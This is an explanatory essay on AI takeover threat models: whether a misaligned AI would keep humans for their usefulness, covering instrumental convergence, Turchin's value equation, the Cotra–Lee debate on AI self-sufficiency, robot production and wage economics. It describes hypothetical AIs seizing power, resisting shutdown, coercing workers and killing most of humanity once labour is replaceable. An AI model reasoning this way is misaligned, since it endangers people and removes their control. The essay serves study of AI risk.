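# Whether a power-seeking AI would keep humans because they are useful, and how that compares with extinction

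## What does it mean for an AI to keep humans because they are useful?

Instrumental preservation means that an AI keeps humans alive because they are useful to it, while placing no value on their lives as such. The idea is part of the study of AI takeover, a hypothetical event in which misaligned AIs (AIs whose goals go seriously against what their developers intended) seize effectively all power over the world without human agreement. Most writers on takeover ask how likely it is and how to prevent it. Fewer consider what would happen to people after a takeover, and much of that work is in informal papers and forum threads.

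An AI has a terminal reason to keep someone alive if it values that person's life for its own sake, and an instrumental reason if keeping them alive serves some other goal, as when a farmer keeps a horse to pull a plough. People usually start by assuming that a misaligned AI would have no terminal reason to keep humans alive, and that its instrumental reasons would mostly count against doing so.

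### The argument from indifference

In an early version of this argument, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) claimed that even a chess-playing robot, without special precautions, would resist being turned off and would acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. A robot that is switched off wins no more games, so one that plans ahead will try to prevent that. More computers and energy help it play, so it will try to get them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation, he listed the resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and added that such a system does not, to begin with, care whom it hurts in getting them. He made the point more generally in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), arguing that most goals need physical and computational resources and that more resources usually allow a better result.

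Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and developed them in *Superintelligence* (2014). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable AI need not be kind. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These aims include staying in existence and acquiring resources.

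Bostrom argues that even an AI with a modest goal might keep using resources after it had achieved the goal. His example is an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent carries on if using the resources has no downside and it has no better use for them. The argument depends heavily on those two conditions. An agent with several competing aims, or one that counts a job as finished, would not behave this way. Bostrom mentions people in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

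In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an AI that neither likes nor dislikes humans could kill them without coming after them. If it surrounds the sun with energy collectors, for example, the Earth freezes. Some readers reply that the AI might as well mine asteroids and leave humans alone, since there is vastly more energy and matter elsewhere. Soares answers that it can harvest both the sun and the biosphere, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than the harvesting takes. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky repeat the point in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which supplements their 2025 book. They imagine an AI that cares about perhaps millions of strange things, none of which it could best achieve by keeping today's humans "happy and alive and free".

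The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Soares's post, did not dispute that a takeover could kill billions. But he thought the extra resources an AI would gain by killing people were such a small share of the total that even a faint preference for or against keeping humans alive would outweigh them. Much of the disagreement about human survival is about how strong the incentive to kill is. Soares has given a reason to think the incentive exists, but its strength remains an open question.

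### From seeking power to taking over

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has become the standard modern statement of the worry about power-seeking AI. It breaks the worry into six premises about the period to 2070: (1) it becomes possible to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power would do for them; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use; (4) some of the systems in use do seek power, causing over a trillion dollars of damage; (5) the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5%, and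 by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He calls these numbers subjective and unstable.

Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical hypothesis that could be false of a particular system. For example, he imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and schemes to send all the power to one town, but the AI never considers a plan that involves gaining power over people. In his version of the argument, harming people may be useful to an AI if they threaten its plans or compete with it for resources, even if it has no use for their atoms.

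As an existing example, Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, because whoever controlled them tended to win. As he says, the result is a small one, because the environment was simple and it isn't clear how much planning the AIs were doing.

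The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that showing power would be useful to an AI falls well short of showing that it would take over. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he observes that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims, that power would help with many goals and that many agents would actually pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too. An argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

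Thorstad finds that the best-known mathematical results do not establish that an AI would take over. In a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent drains any region of the universe it is indifferent to whenever the resources are more useful to it elsewhere, but that indifference is an assumption of the model. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved results in 2021 that, on Thorstad's reading, concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which fall far short of world domination. A takeover could still happen, but the question of usefulness is conditional: if an AI took over, and if it did not value people for their own sake, would it keep any?

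### What a takeover could leave behind

A takeover that lasts brings disempowerment with it, since humans have then permanently lost control over their collective future. They may or may not be alive. Carlsmith compares the position of chimpanzees: no single person or institution rules the world, but the chimpanzees have no say in it. A human version might have people still living in their cities and raising children while AI systems run the industry, the research and the weapons, and no election or revolt could change where things are going. (Whether that would itself be a catastrophe is a matter of dispute.)

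Extinction means that no living human remains, as on Soares's frozen Earth.

Partial preservation covers cases in which some people survive but many die, or the survivors live in confinement, in storage or permanently without power. In *Message to Any Future AI*, the catastrophic-risk researcher Alexey Turchin (2021) calculates that an AI could keep a small group of humans on a single space base of a few thousand tons or less. This would take far fewer resources than sparing the whole Earth, which the AI might otherwise use as building material. Turchin also asks any AI that finds it necessary to kill humanity to do so reversibly, by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them.

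That last request is hard to classify. Frozen people whom the AI could revive are in storage, which counts as partial preservation. If only the scans are left, nobody is alive and the outcome is extinction, however good the records are. An AI interested in people purely for the information they carry might see no difference between the two.

### Three ways to have a reason

Horses are a helpful comparison. Soares notes that the horse population fell dramatically once there were cars, and that the horses kept after they stopped being economically useful are kept because some people enjoy having them. One could add that the owner of a boarding stable keeps horses that are no use to the owner, who may not even like them, because someone else pays for their upkeep.

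An AI might spare humans because they are useful, for example as workers or as a source of information. It might also spare them because it cares about them slightly. Christiano argues that preferences form in messy ways and that many possible minds would care at least a little about the civilization that made them. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Finally, an AI might spare humans because a third party would reward it for doing so. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store human brain states and sell them to aliens.

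One way to distinguish these reasons for keeping humans is to imagine offering the AI a machine that does everything the humans do for it but uses fewer resources. If the AI kept humans only as workers, it would take the machine and no longer need them. If it cared about them slightly, it would keep them anyway. If it kept them for a reward, its choice would depend on whether whoever gives the reward would accept the machine instead.

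Usefulness, slight caring and an outside reward could each lead an AI to keep humans, but only usefulness is a purely instrumental reason. If the AI cares about humans even slightly, their survival is one of its final goals. An outside reward is a mixed case. The AI spares people to get the reward, which is an instrumental reason, but the people need not contribute anything through their own abilities, and the arrangement may depend on someone else valuing them for their own sake. The AI's own reason can also stop being instrumental. Bostrom points out that an agent that needs others to trust its promises might adopt keeping promises as a final goal. An AI that spares humans because it once bound itself in this way is no longer doing so for the reward.

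### Adding up the reasons

Turchin wrote his paper as an open letter that he hopes will persuade some future AI, and it includes an equation for the value to an AI of preserving humans. He adds the value of satisfying the owners of a simulation, the value of other uses of humans, and the value of honouring an acausal deal. He then subtracts the value of permanently removing the risk that humans pose and the value of their atoms and habitat. The simulation term reflects the possibility that the AI is inside a computer simulation whose owners are testing how it treats its makers. An acausal deal is a bargain between parties who cannot communicate, each of whom acts on a prediction of what the other will do.

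An adapted version is more convenient. Write *V(t)* for the net value to the AI, judged at time *t*, of keeping humans alive:

*V(t) = S + O + R − C − D − M*

| Term | What it counts | Counterpart in Turchin |
|---|---|---|
| *S*, services | Work, information and other uses the AI already has for people | Other instrumental uses |
| *O*, option value | The worth of not destroying something it may turn out to need | No separate term |
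| *R*, outside rewards | Whatever others would give the AI for sparing people | Simulation owners and acausal deals |
| *C*, upkeep cost | Energy, effort and delay spent on keeping people alive | No separate term |
| *D*, danger | The harm people might do to the AI or its plans | Preventing risks from humans |
| *M*, matter and habitat | What the AI could do with human bodies and the places people live | Atoms and habitat |

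Turchin discusses option value and upkeep in his text, but they are separate terms here because they can vary independently of the rest. An AI may have no present use for people and still hesitate to do something it can't reverse. The atoms in a human body may also be nearly worthless to it, while the farmland, breathable air and mild climate that the body needs are a burden to maintain.

According to Turchin, humans survive only if the sum stays above zero at every time *t*, which is a much stricter condition than being worth keeping on average. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that upkeep, danger and matter together subtract 3 units a year, and that human services add 10 units a year while the AI's factories depend on human labour and 1 unit a year after that. Over a century, the total might well be positive. But once the factories can run without humans, these terms sum to −2 a year. The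 AI then does better without humans unless option value and outside rewards together come to more than 2, because the sum gives no credit for past services.

The condition is slightly less harsh than it sounds if the AI looks ahead. One bad year would not be reason enough to eliminate humans if the AI expected them to be useful again later, since that expectation counts as option value. The danger is a moment when keeping humans has negative expected value for the AI, even counting their future usefulness. Because extinction is permanent, one such moment is enough if the AI acts on it. Bostrom gave much the same warning about relying on instrumental motives for safety. An AI might be put in a situation where it gets what it wants by promoting human welfare, but if it later found itself in one where it could get more by destroying us, its behaviour would change at once.

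Turchin believes that the condition can be met. A young AI can use whatever matter is nearby and is at real risk of being switched off. One that has spread across half the galaxy hardly needs the Earth, and the people on it pose no threat. So *D* and *M* shrink as the AI grows, and the most dangerous period is the beginning. This seems right, but the benefits of keeping people also shrink, and he acknowledges that the comparison ends up being between two very small quantities. He mostly asserts, rather than shows, that the benefits always remain larger. He puts the usefulness of humans at 1% of the total utility of all the AI's resources without deriving the figure, and he is writing to persuade. He estimates the chance that such messages would make an unsafe AI safer at around 1%. The equation is best read as a list of factors to weigh, whose values are still unknown.

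Whether an AI would keep humans because they are useful also depends on what else it could make from them. Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI stops trading with you once it can rearrange your atoms into an even better trading partner. He suggests that cows have been safe from this so far partly because nobody yet knows how to turn a cow's parts into something more useful to us than a cow.

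*M* must be the value of the best thing the AI could make from the same matter and space, which may be far more than their value as raw material. *S* can count only the advantage people have over the alternative. Turchin proposes that humans could sort garbage, but concedes that nanotechnology could surely do it more efficiently. In that case the sorting adds nothing to *S*, however well people do it. If matter is plentiful, the AI could build its sorting machines out of asteroids and leave the humans where they are. Then *M* is small too, and the decision depends on the remaining terms. But human labour is a reason to keep people alive only to the extent that it is hard for the AI to replace, and it is hardest to replace at the start, while the machines still need people to repair them.

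## How long would an AI need human workers?

At present, AI systems depend on people for almost all physical work. They run on chips in data centres that technicians maintain. Other people operate the power stations, repair the power lines, make the spare parts and mine the raw materials. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would probably soon lose its electricity and stop running. So even an AI that doesn't care about people has a strong reason to keep some of them alive for as long as machines can't do this work.

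Spending more money does not quickly remove this need. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a shortage of skilled labour near large AI projects could delay them and leave capital idle. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis* reports that chip makers will need a million more skilled workers by 2030.

### What self-sufficiency would take

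In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a milestone for when AI would no longer need human workers: a completely self-sufficient AI population. She defines this as a set of AI systems and physical infrastructure that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The infrastructure includes the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

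Just to keep running, the AIs would have to maintain and eventually replace their power supply and buildings, probably with many robots. Increasing their numbers would be harder. At first they could fit more copies onto the same hardware by making their software more efficient, but once those gains ran out, robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuit patterns with light), and construct new buildings and power plants. Over longer periods the AIs would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with heat and pollution from their own industry. They might also need protection against geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances from the sun that can damage power grids.

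AI systems do not meet the definition just by being able to do the work. If they could run a power grid through robots but people still ran it, the robots would not be in place when the people died. Cotra expects this gap between ability and use to last at most a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would hurry to automate whatever they could.

She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. On her estimate, if a plague killed every human in early 2036, the AIs could probably carry on for centuries.

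But the need for human labour may stop protecting people some time before AIs meet Cotra's definition. To do without people, an AI would only have to keep running on the remaining equipment and supplies until it could build whatever else it needed.

### A ten-year forecast and a fifty-year one

Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics for *Understanding AI*, thinks ten years is far too soon for AI to become self-sufficient. He and Cotra debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

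Lee draws on his reporting about robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a company called Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver lunch, and wrote that the robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's driverless taxis work, but the company will still need years to build enough of them. Once someone has a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a human body, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. He doesn't think anyone is close to that prototype.

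Cotra replies that companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand. The robots aren't very useful yet, and she suspects this is mostly because of their software. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots useful, and how long an AI needed human workers would depend on how many robots there were. Lee thinks the robots' bodies also fall short, because their hands aren't good enough and they don't last long enough.

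A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. As Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, recalls it, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that robots lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, so there is no data to train them on. She also gave the usual reply, that self-driving cars make up for weaker vision with radar and lidar, and robots could likewise use other sensors in place of human touch.

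The evidence on robot hands slightly favors Cotra's view. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) observe that software has often compensated for poor hardware. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence do high-precision tasks with simple grippers, and warehouse work doesn't require full dexterity. Better hands are also coming onto the market. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* reports that AgiLink, a Chinese manufacturer, has made over 15,000 robot hands and has launched one with touch sensing across its whole surface. This doesn't show that such a hand can do a mechanic's job. But Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

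His point about repair is harder to answer. He imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. If factories make *P* robots a year and each lasts *L* years before it is beyond repair, the number at work settles at about *P × L*. With 10 million new robots a year, that is 100 million if each lasts ten years, 10 million if each lasts one year, and about 190,000 if each lasts a week. Repairs would raise these numbers, but they also take labour.

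Manufacturers do report some progress. The Chinese company UBTECH claims that its Walker S3 factory robot can work for up to eight hours without stopping and that quick-release arms have cut repair time by 76%, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長*). Neither figure gives a value for *L*, since a robot that is quicker to repair may still break every week.

### How many robots there are, and what they do

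Shipments of humanoid robots are growing fast from a very small base. Fortune (2026) cites a count of more than 13,000 shipped in 2025, while Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000. Shipments passed 22,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The firm counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000 (IT之家, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, 2026). These numbers are uncertain, since ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts for the first half of the year that range from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone.

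Lee said that a rapid takeoff in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments look set to triple in 2026, so perhaps he should already be a little less confident. But most of the robots are not doing the work an AI would need humans for. Counterpoint Research finds that over 60% of first-half shipments went to entertainment, performance, data production and research. Manufacturing received 13%, and warehousing and logistics 5%, or roughly 4,000 robots in total for all the world's factories and warehouses. According to IT之家, most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve or guide the public in places like theme parks and shops, and factory use was still at the proof-of-concept stage.

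Ordinary factory robots, mostly arms bolted to the floor, are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number in use at a record 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year. The federation expects companies to install 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, according to *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Installations would therefore grow by about 7% a year, far too slowly to count as a takeoff. South Korea leads the countries listed by The Robot Report, a trade publication, with 1,220 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees. Even there, factories employ about eight people per robot. This fits Lee's expectation that specialised machines will take over 95 to 99% of a job while a person does the rest.

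Output could rise much faster if the robots became truly useful. Denain and Rivière think that if demand explodes at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. For comparison, the market research firm IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030.

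In Denain and Rivière's analysis, the tightest constraint on making humanoid robots is the reducer, a gearbox that trades a motor's speed for the force needed to move a limb. The world makes about 3 million reducers of one important type a year and each humanoid uses six, so output can't exceed 500,000 robots a year until suppliers expand. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build other robots. Both probably make their output estimates too low for a world with very capable AI.

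On these figures, Lee's 10 to 20 years from prototype to 100 million robots looks slow but not unreasonable. Building that many would take a decade at 10 million a year, or less than four years if output started there and doubled every year. Cotra's ten-year forecast looks possible with robots if their software becomes good enough in the next few years and the machines last. Her five-year possibility is harder to reach with robots, since only several million humanoids would exist by early 2031 even if most things went well. Either that small fleet would have to be enough, or the AI would need some other technology.

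### Tacit knowledge, profit and other routes

Even with enough robots, an AI would still need to know how to do the work. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip plants. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that aren't in any textbook. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge, because automating those jobs would be profitable. She adds that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by reading and experimenting.

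Lee's thought experiment is a good argument against killing the specialists without warning. It is weaker if an AI has first spent several years running the plants alongside them and recording every setting they change, which an AI in control of the world could arrange.

Collier thought that a chip plant able to run itself would be enormously valuable. Lee wasn't sure, because replacing the staff saves their salaries but may not make the plant any faster. Collier answered that the United States has too few trained people to expand chip production at home. Cotra added that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI companies' chips, is not expanding fast enough for the demand she expects, so there will be strong pressure to build more plants. Manufacturing Today's *The US chip boom has a 157,000-worker problem* supports Collier on the shortage, arguing that extra investment cannot deliver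 the expected capacity without enough technical talent. The shortage also supports Lee's claim that the knowledge is hard to pass on.

Collier also asked about the thousands of components further up the supply chain, where there may be little to gain from automating any single step. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to automate these jobs together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. After a takeover, profit would matter much less, so an AI that regarded its human workers as a weak point could replace them even at a loss.

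Cotra also thinks AI might become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Very capable AI systems might direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that could replicate themselves and do the building. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find some way to become self-sufficient, but thinks it could take decades. He compares robots with aircraft, which outperform birds in some ways, although nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. There is very little evidence for testing either view. Much of the chance of very early self-sufficiency depends on this route, so readers who doubt that intelligence can speed up laboratory work so dramatically have reason to expect it later than Cotra does.

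### People as the AI's hands

Mental work is automating much faster than physical work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic job tasks, though AI's economic effects remained muted. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives a median estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with very wide error bars, based partly on how much text GPT-5 has to process to match a person's working day. So one company might be able to run the equivalent of millions of office workers in software, while manufacturers worldwide have shipped only tens of thousands of humanoid robots. An AI could well plan a mine's work better than its managers do and still need a person to climb down and clear a blockage.

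Cotra and Lee agree that this stage would come before full self-sufficiency. In the version they discuss, people wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI tells them what to do. The workers need few skills because the AI supplies the expertise. Cotra and Lee disagree about how long this stage would last. Lee thinks such a society would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. Cotra expects a much shorter interval. She told 80,000 Hours in an interview that AI would probably surpass the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. It could then use human labour to build robots for itself, and within a year or two it might no longer need human workers to make more of itself.

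They also disagree about numbers. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough, working alongside millions of robots that do most of the physical work. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because jobs like climbing telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect cables are scattered across the world. In his example, if the AI needs ore from a mine in Chile, a person has to be there for the 1% of the work that robots can't do. He is unsure of the total, and at one point says it could be millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, which Lee does not dispute. She would like someone to map the whole chain of dependence and track how the number falls.

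Lee and Cotra differ partly because they have economies of different sizes in mind. Lee counts what a modern civilization needs, with all its products. An AI that had taken over could stop making most of them, although its workers would still need food, housing and medicine. But the scattered jobs are still a problem for Cotra's number, since a few thousand people can't be near every mine and power line. Her figure makes more sense for a compact industrial base that draws on stockpiles than for one that replaces today's supply chains.

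Building the replacements might not take many people either. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 very large factories, with some 40,000 workers to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These figures leave out the people who mine the metals, make the components and generate the power, so the real total would be at least several times higher, though still a tiny part of the world's workforce.

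### How far dependence protects people

Cotra points out that an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. For now, this is a good reason not to expect an AI to kill everyone at once on purpose. The argument assumes that the AI needs to keep running and understands what it depends on. An AI that could reach its goal in a week would not have this reason to hold back, and one that misjudged how well its robots worked could destroy itself along with everyone else.

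An AI's need for human workers would protect people from extinction but not from much else. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. They could manipulate or coerce some humans into building what they lacked, perhaps in secret. Needing workers might also become less of an obstacle to takeover as the number needed fell. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers has to keep much of society functioning and obedient, whereas one that needs a few thousand could get by with a small group of captives or willing collaborators.

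An AI's need for some people would also not protect the rest. Fifty million workers would be about 0.6% of a world population of eight billion. If each of them needed nine others to grow food, provide care and raise children, the total would be 500 million, or about 6%. These numbers are illustrative, but even on an estimate like Lee's, most of humanity could die without the AI running short of labour.

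The AI may also be able to do without people before it is fully self-sufficient. If the machines, fuel and spare parts they left behind could keep it running for *B* years, and it needed *A* years to automate everything else, it could survive without anyone as soon as *A* was less than *B*. With everyone dead, nearly all other demand for electricity would disappear, and the AI would have all the world's chips, so it might not need to make new ones for years. Power stations and cooling systems would need attention much sooner, but an AI with a modest number of good robots might judge that it could keep a few sites running and rebuild from there.

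This would be risky, because a mistake about *A* or *B* would be fatal to the AI. A patient AI would rather keep its human workers until the robots had proved reliable. It would have a reason to hurry only if leaving people alive were also risky, for instance because they might shut it down or build a rival.

Human labour could also remain useful after the AI was able to survive without it. In a later essay for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates three levels of automation. At adequacy, machines can just barely keep a sector going with no people in it. At parity, removing the machines would slow the sector down more than removing the people would. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left. She believes no major sector has reached adequacy yet, except possibly AI research.

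Between adequacy and supremacy, an AI that killed its workers would survive but produce less. Human services (*S*) would still add to the sum *V(t)*, but they would have to outweigh people's upkeep, the danger they pose and the space they take up. Cotra expects this period to last about three years in AI research, with two years from adequacy to parity and one more to supremacy. For the production of chips, power and robots, she thinks the pace would depend mainly on how quickly companies could roll out AI and build machines for it to operate. Once AI reached supremacy in production, human labour would no longer be worth the effort of managing the workers or the food they ate.

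## Would trade with humans still pay once machines can do everything?

Even if machines did every job better than people, an AI might still gain by trading with people. The reason is comparative advantage, which the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo used to explain why countries trade. It depends on what each producer gives up to make a good, rather than on how quickly they can make it.

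Suppose that in an hour a human can make 1 unit of good A or 2 units of good B, and a machine can make 1,000 of A or 500 of B.

| | A per hour | B per hour | A given up for each B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Machine | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |

Suppose a machine can make 1,000 units of A or 500 of B in an hour, while a human can make 1 of A or 2 of B. The machine gives up 2 A for each B it makes, and the human gives up only half an A. If the human spends an hour on B instead of A, there are 2 more B and 1 less A. The machine can then make 2 fewer B, which frees 14.4 seconds, enough to make 4 more A. Together they end up with as much B as before and 3 more A. If they trade one for one, the human gets 2 A for an hour's work instead of 1, and the machine's owner gives up 2 A to get 2 B instead of 4 A.

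Any price between 0.5 and 2 units of A for each B leaves both better off, so the human can earn between 1 and 4 A an hour. The owner won't pay more than 4 A, because the machine could do the human's hour of work in 14.4 seconds.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) uses this reasoning to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at all of them. In his example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power to see a patient for an hour produces $1,000 of value, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, so if the human sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, the total is $2,200. Smith thinks cheaper computing wouldn't change this, because a richer society would find more valuable things for AI to do.

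His argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of computing power. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he complained that many readers had missed this condition. He now describes the economic danger as AI taking so much land and energy that too little is left for people, and he favours laws to prevent it. He also assumes that humans own the AI, which would no longer be true after a takeover.

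### Land, energy and copies

The example has so far assumed that the human needs no resources to live. Suppose that the land and energy needed to support a person for each hour of work could instead run a machine for one minute. The machine would make about 17 A in that minute, while the human's hour is worth at most 4 A. The human still has a comparative advantage in B and can find work, but the wage would buy less than a quarter of what they need to survive.

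On these numbers, humans are worth keeping as workers only if the resources needed to support them for each hour worked would run a machine for less than 14.4 seconds. A human body uses about 100 watts, which comes to 0.3 kilowatt-hours per hour worked for someone who works eight hours a day. Counting only that energy, the machine would have to draw more than 75 kilowatts for the human to use less energy for the same work. The real threshold is higher because growing food takes much more energy than the food contains.

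Whether machine owners would bid against people for land and energy depends on whether they can get more machines. If the number of machines is fixed and each has all the power it needs, the owners have no use for spare land, and people can have it cheaply. This is the situation Smith has in mind. If the owners can copy their machines, every extra plot lets them run another one, so they will keep bidding until land and energy cost nearly as much as the machines' output is worth. Copying wouldn't lower the wage in this example, because an hour of human work would still save 14.4 seconds of machine time. But the things the worker has to buy would become far more expensive.

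Smith accepts that energy could become the only limit on AI, and that starving people could then make economic sense. He doubts this will happen, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be limiting computing. His argument is reasonable for human-run chip factories, but less reassuring for an AI that has automated the whole supply chain.

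Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes a similar argument with a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y = T × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ*

Here *T* is the level of technology, *L* is labour (human and AI together), *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land, and the exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is proportional to *Y/L*. If AI multiplies both labour and capital by *n* while land and technology stay the same, wages are multiplied by *n⁻ᶜ*. With a made-up value of 0.1 for *c*, a thousandfold expansion would halve wages, and a millionfold one would cut them to a quarter of their original level.

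Better technology tends to raise wages, and Barnett thinks it could keep them up for many years, but not forever, because productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He also points out that starvation used to limit how far wages could fall, since fewer workers meant higher pay. That limit disappears if AIs can replace the workers who starve.

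In the essay, published by Epoch AI, Barnett gives roughly a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds are guesses rather than results of the formula, and they allow for regulation and for customers who prefer human workers. Neither would protect wages much if a misaligned AI were in charge, so the odds are probably too low for that case.

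High wages in the meantime would be weak evidence against him. Anton Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) traces today's wages to the Industrial Revolution, when labour replaced land as the scarce factor of production and average returns to labour rose to about 20 times subsistence. In the model in Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages stay high while labour is scarce relative to capital, then drop sharply once automation passes a threshold.

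### What an hour of human work would be worth

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages. He concludes that people would still earn something once AI could do all work, but no more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. In the example, that limit is the 14.4 seconds. If the economy needed B in order to grow, machines would end up making both A and B, because leaving B to humans would limit growth to what a fixed number of people could make.

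Restrepo argues that average wages would be at least as high as before AI, because people could always set up a zone without AI and work there as they used to. He accepts that this fails if land or energy is scarce, since the zone would have to compete for it. He thinks the problem is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both and partly because people own the land. An AI that had taken over might not recognise their ownership, and the zone would survive only if the AI chose to leave it alone.

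Even on Restrepo's assumptions, human work would become a negligible part of the economy. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all computers together could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion people would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. The estimate of 10⁵⁴ is very speculative, but the conclusion would hold even if it were a trillion times too high.

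When the gain from each trade is so small, ordinary problems can wipe it out. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a reply to Smith, points out that explaining a job to a person may take an AI longer than doing it. In the worked example, the owner would do better without a worker who needed more than 14.4 seconds of machine time for instruction and checking per hour of work. The owner would also lose out if the worker wasted more than 4 A worth of materials in an hour, even if the labour were free.

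Comparative advantage gives a reason to think that human services (*S* in the sum *V(t)*) have positive value before these nuisances are counted, but not that this value exceeds the costs of keeping people.

### Horses after the motor car

Something like this has already happened to horses. According to Our World in Data, the number of horses has fallen by about 40% worldwide since 1890, and by about 90% in Europe. Horses could still pull things after motor vehicles arrived, and Smith notes that their feed even became cheaper. But they took up urban land for stables and a lot of human time, and people found more profitable uses for both.

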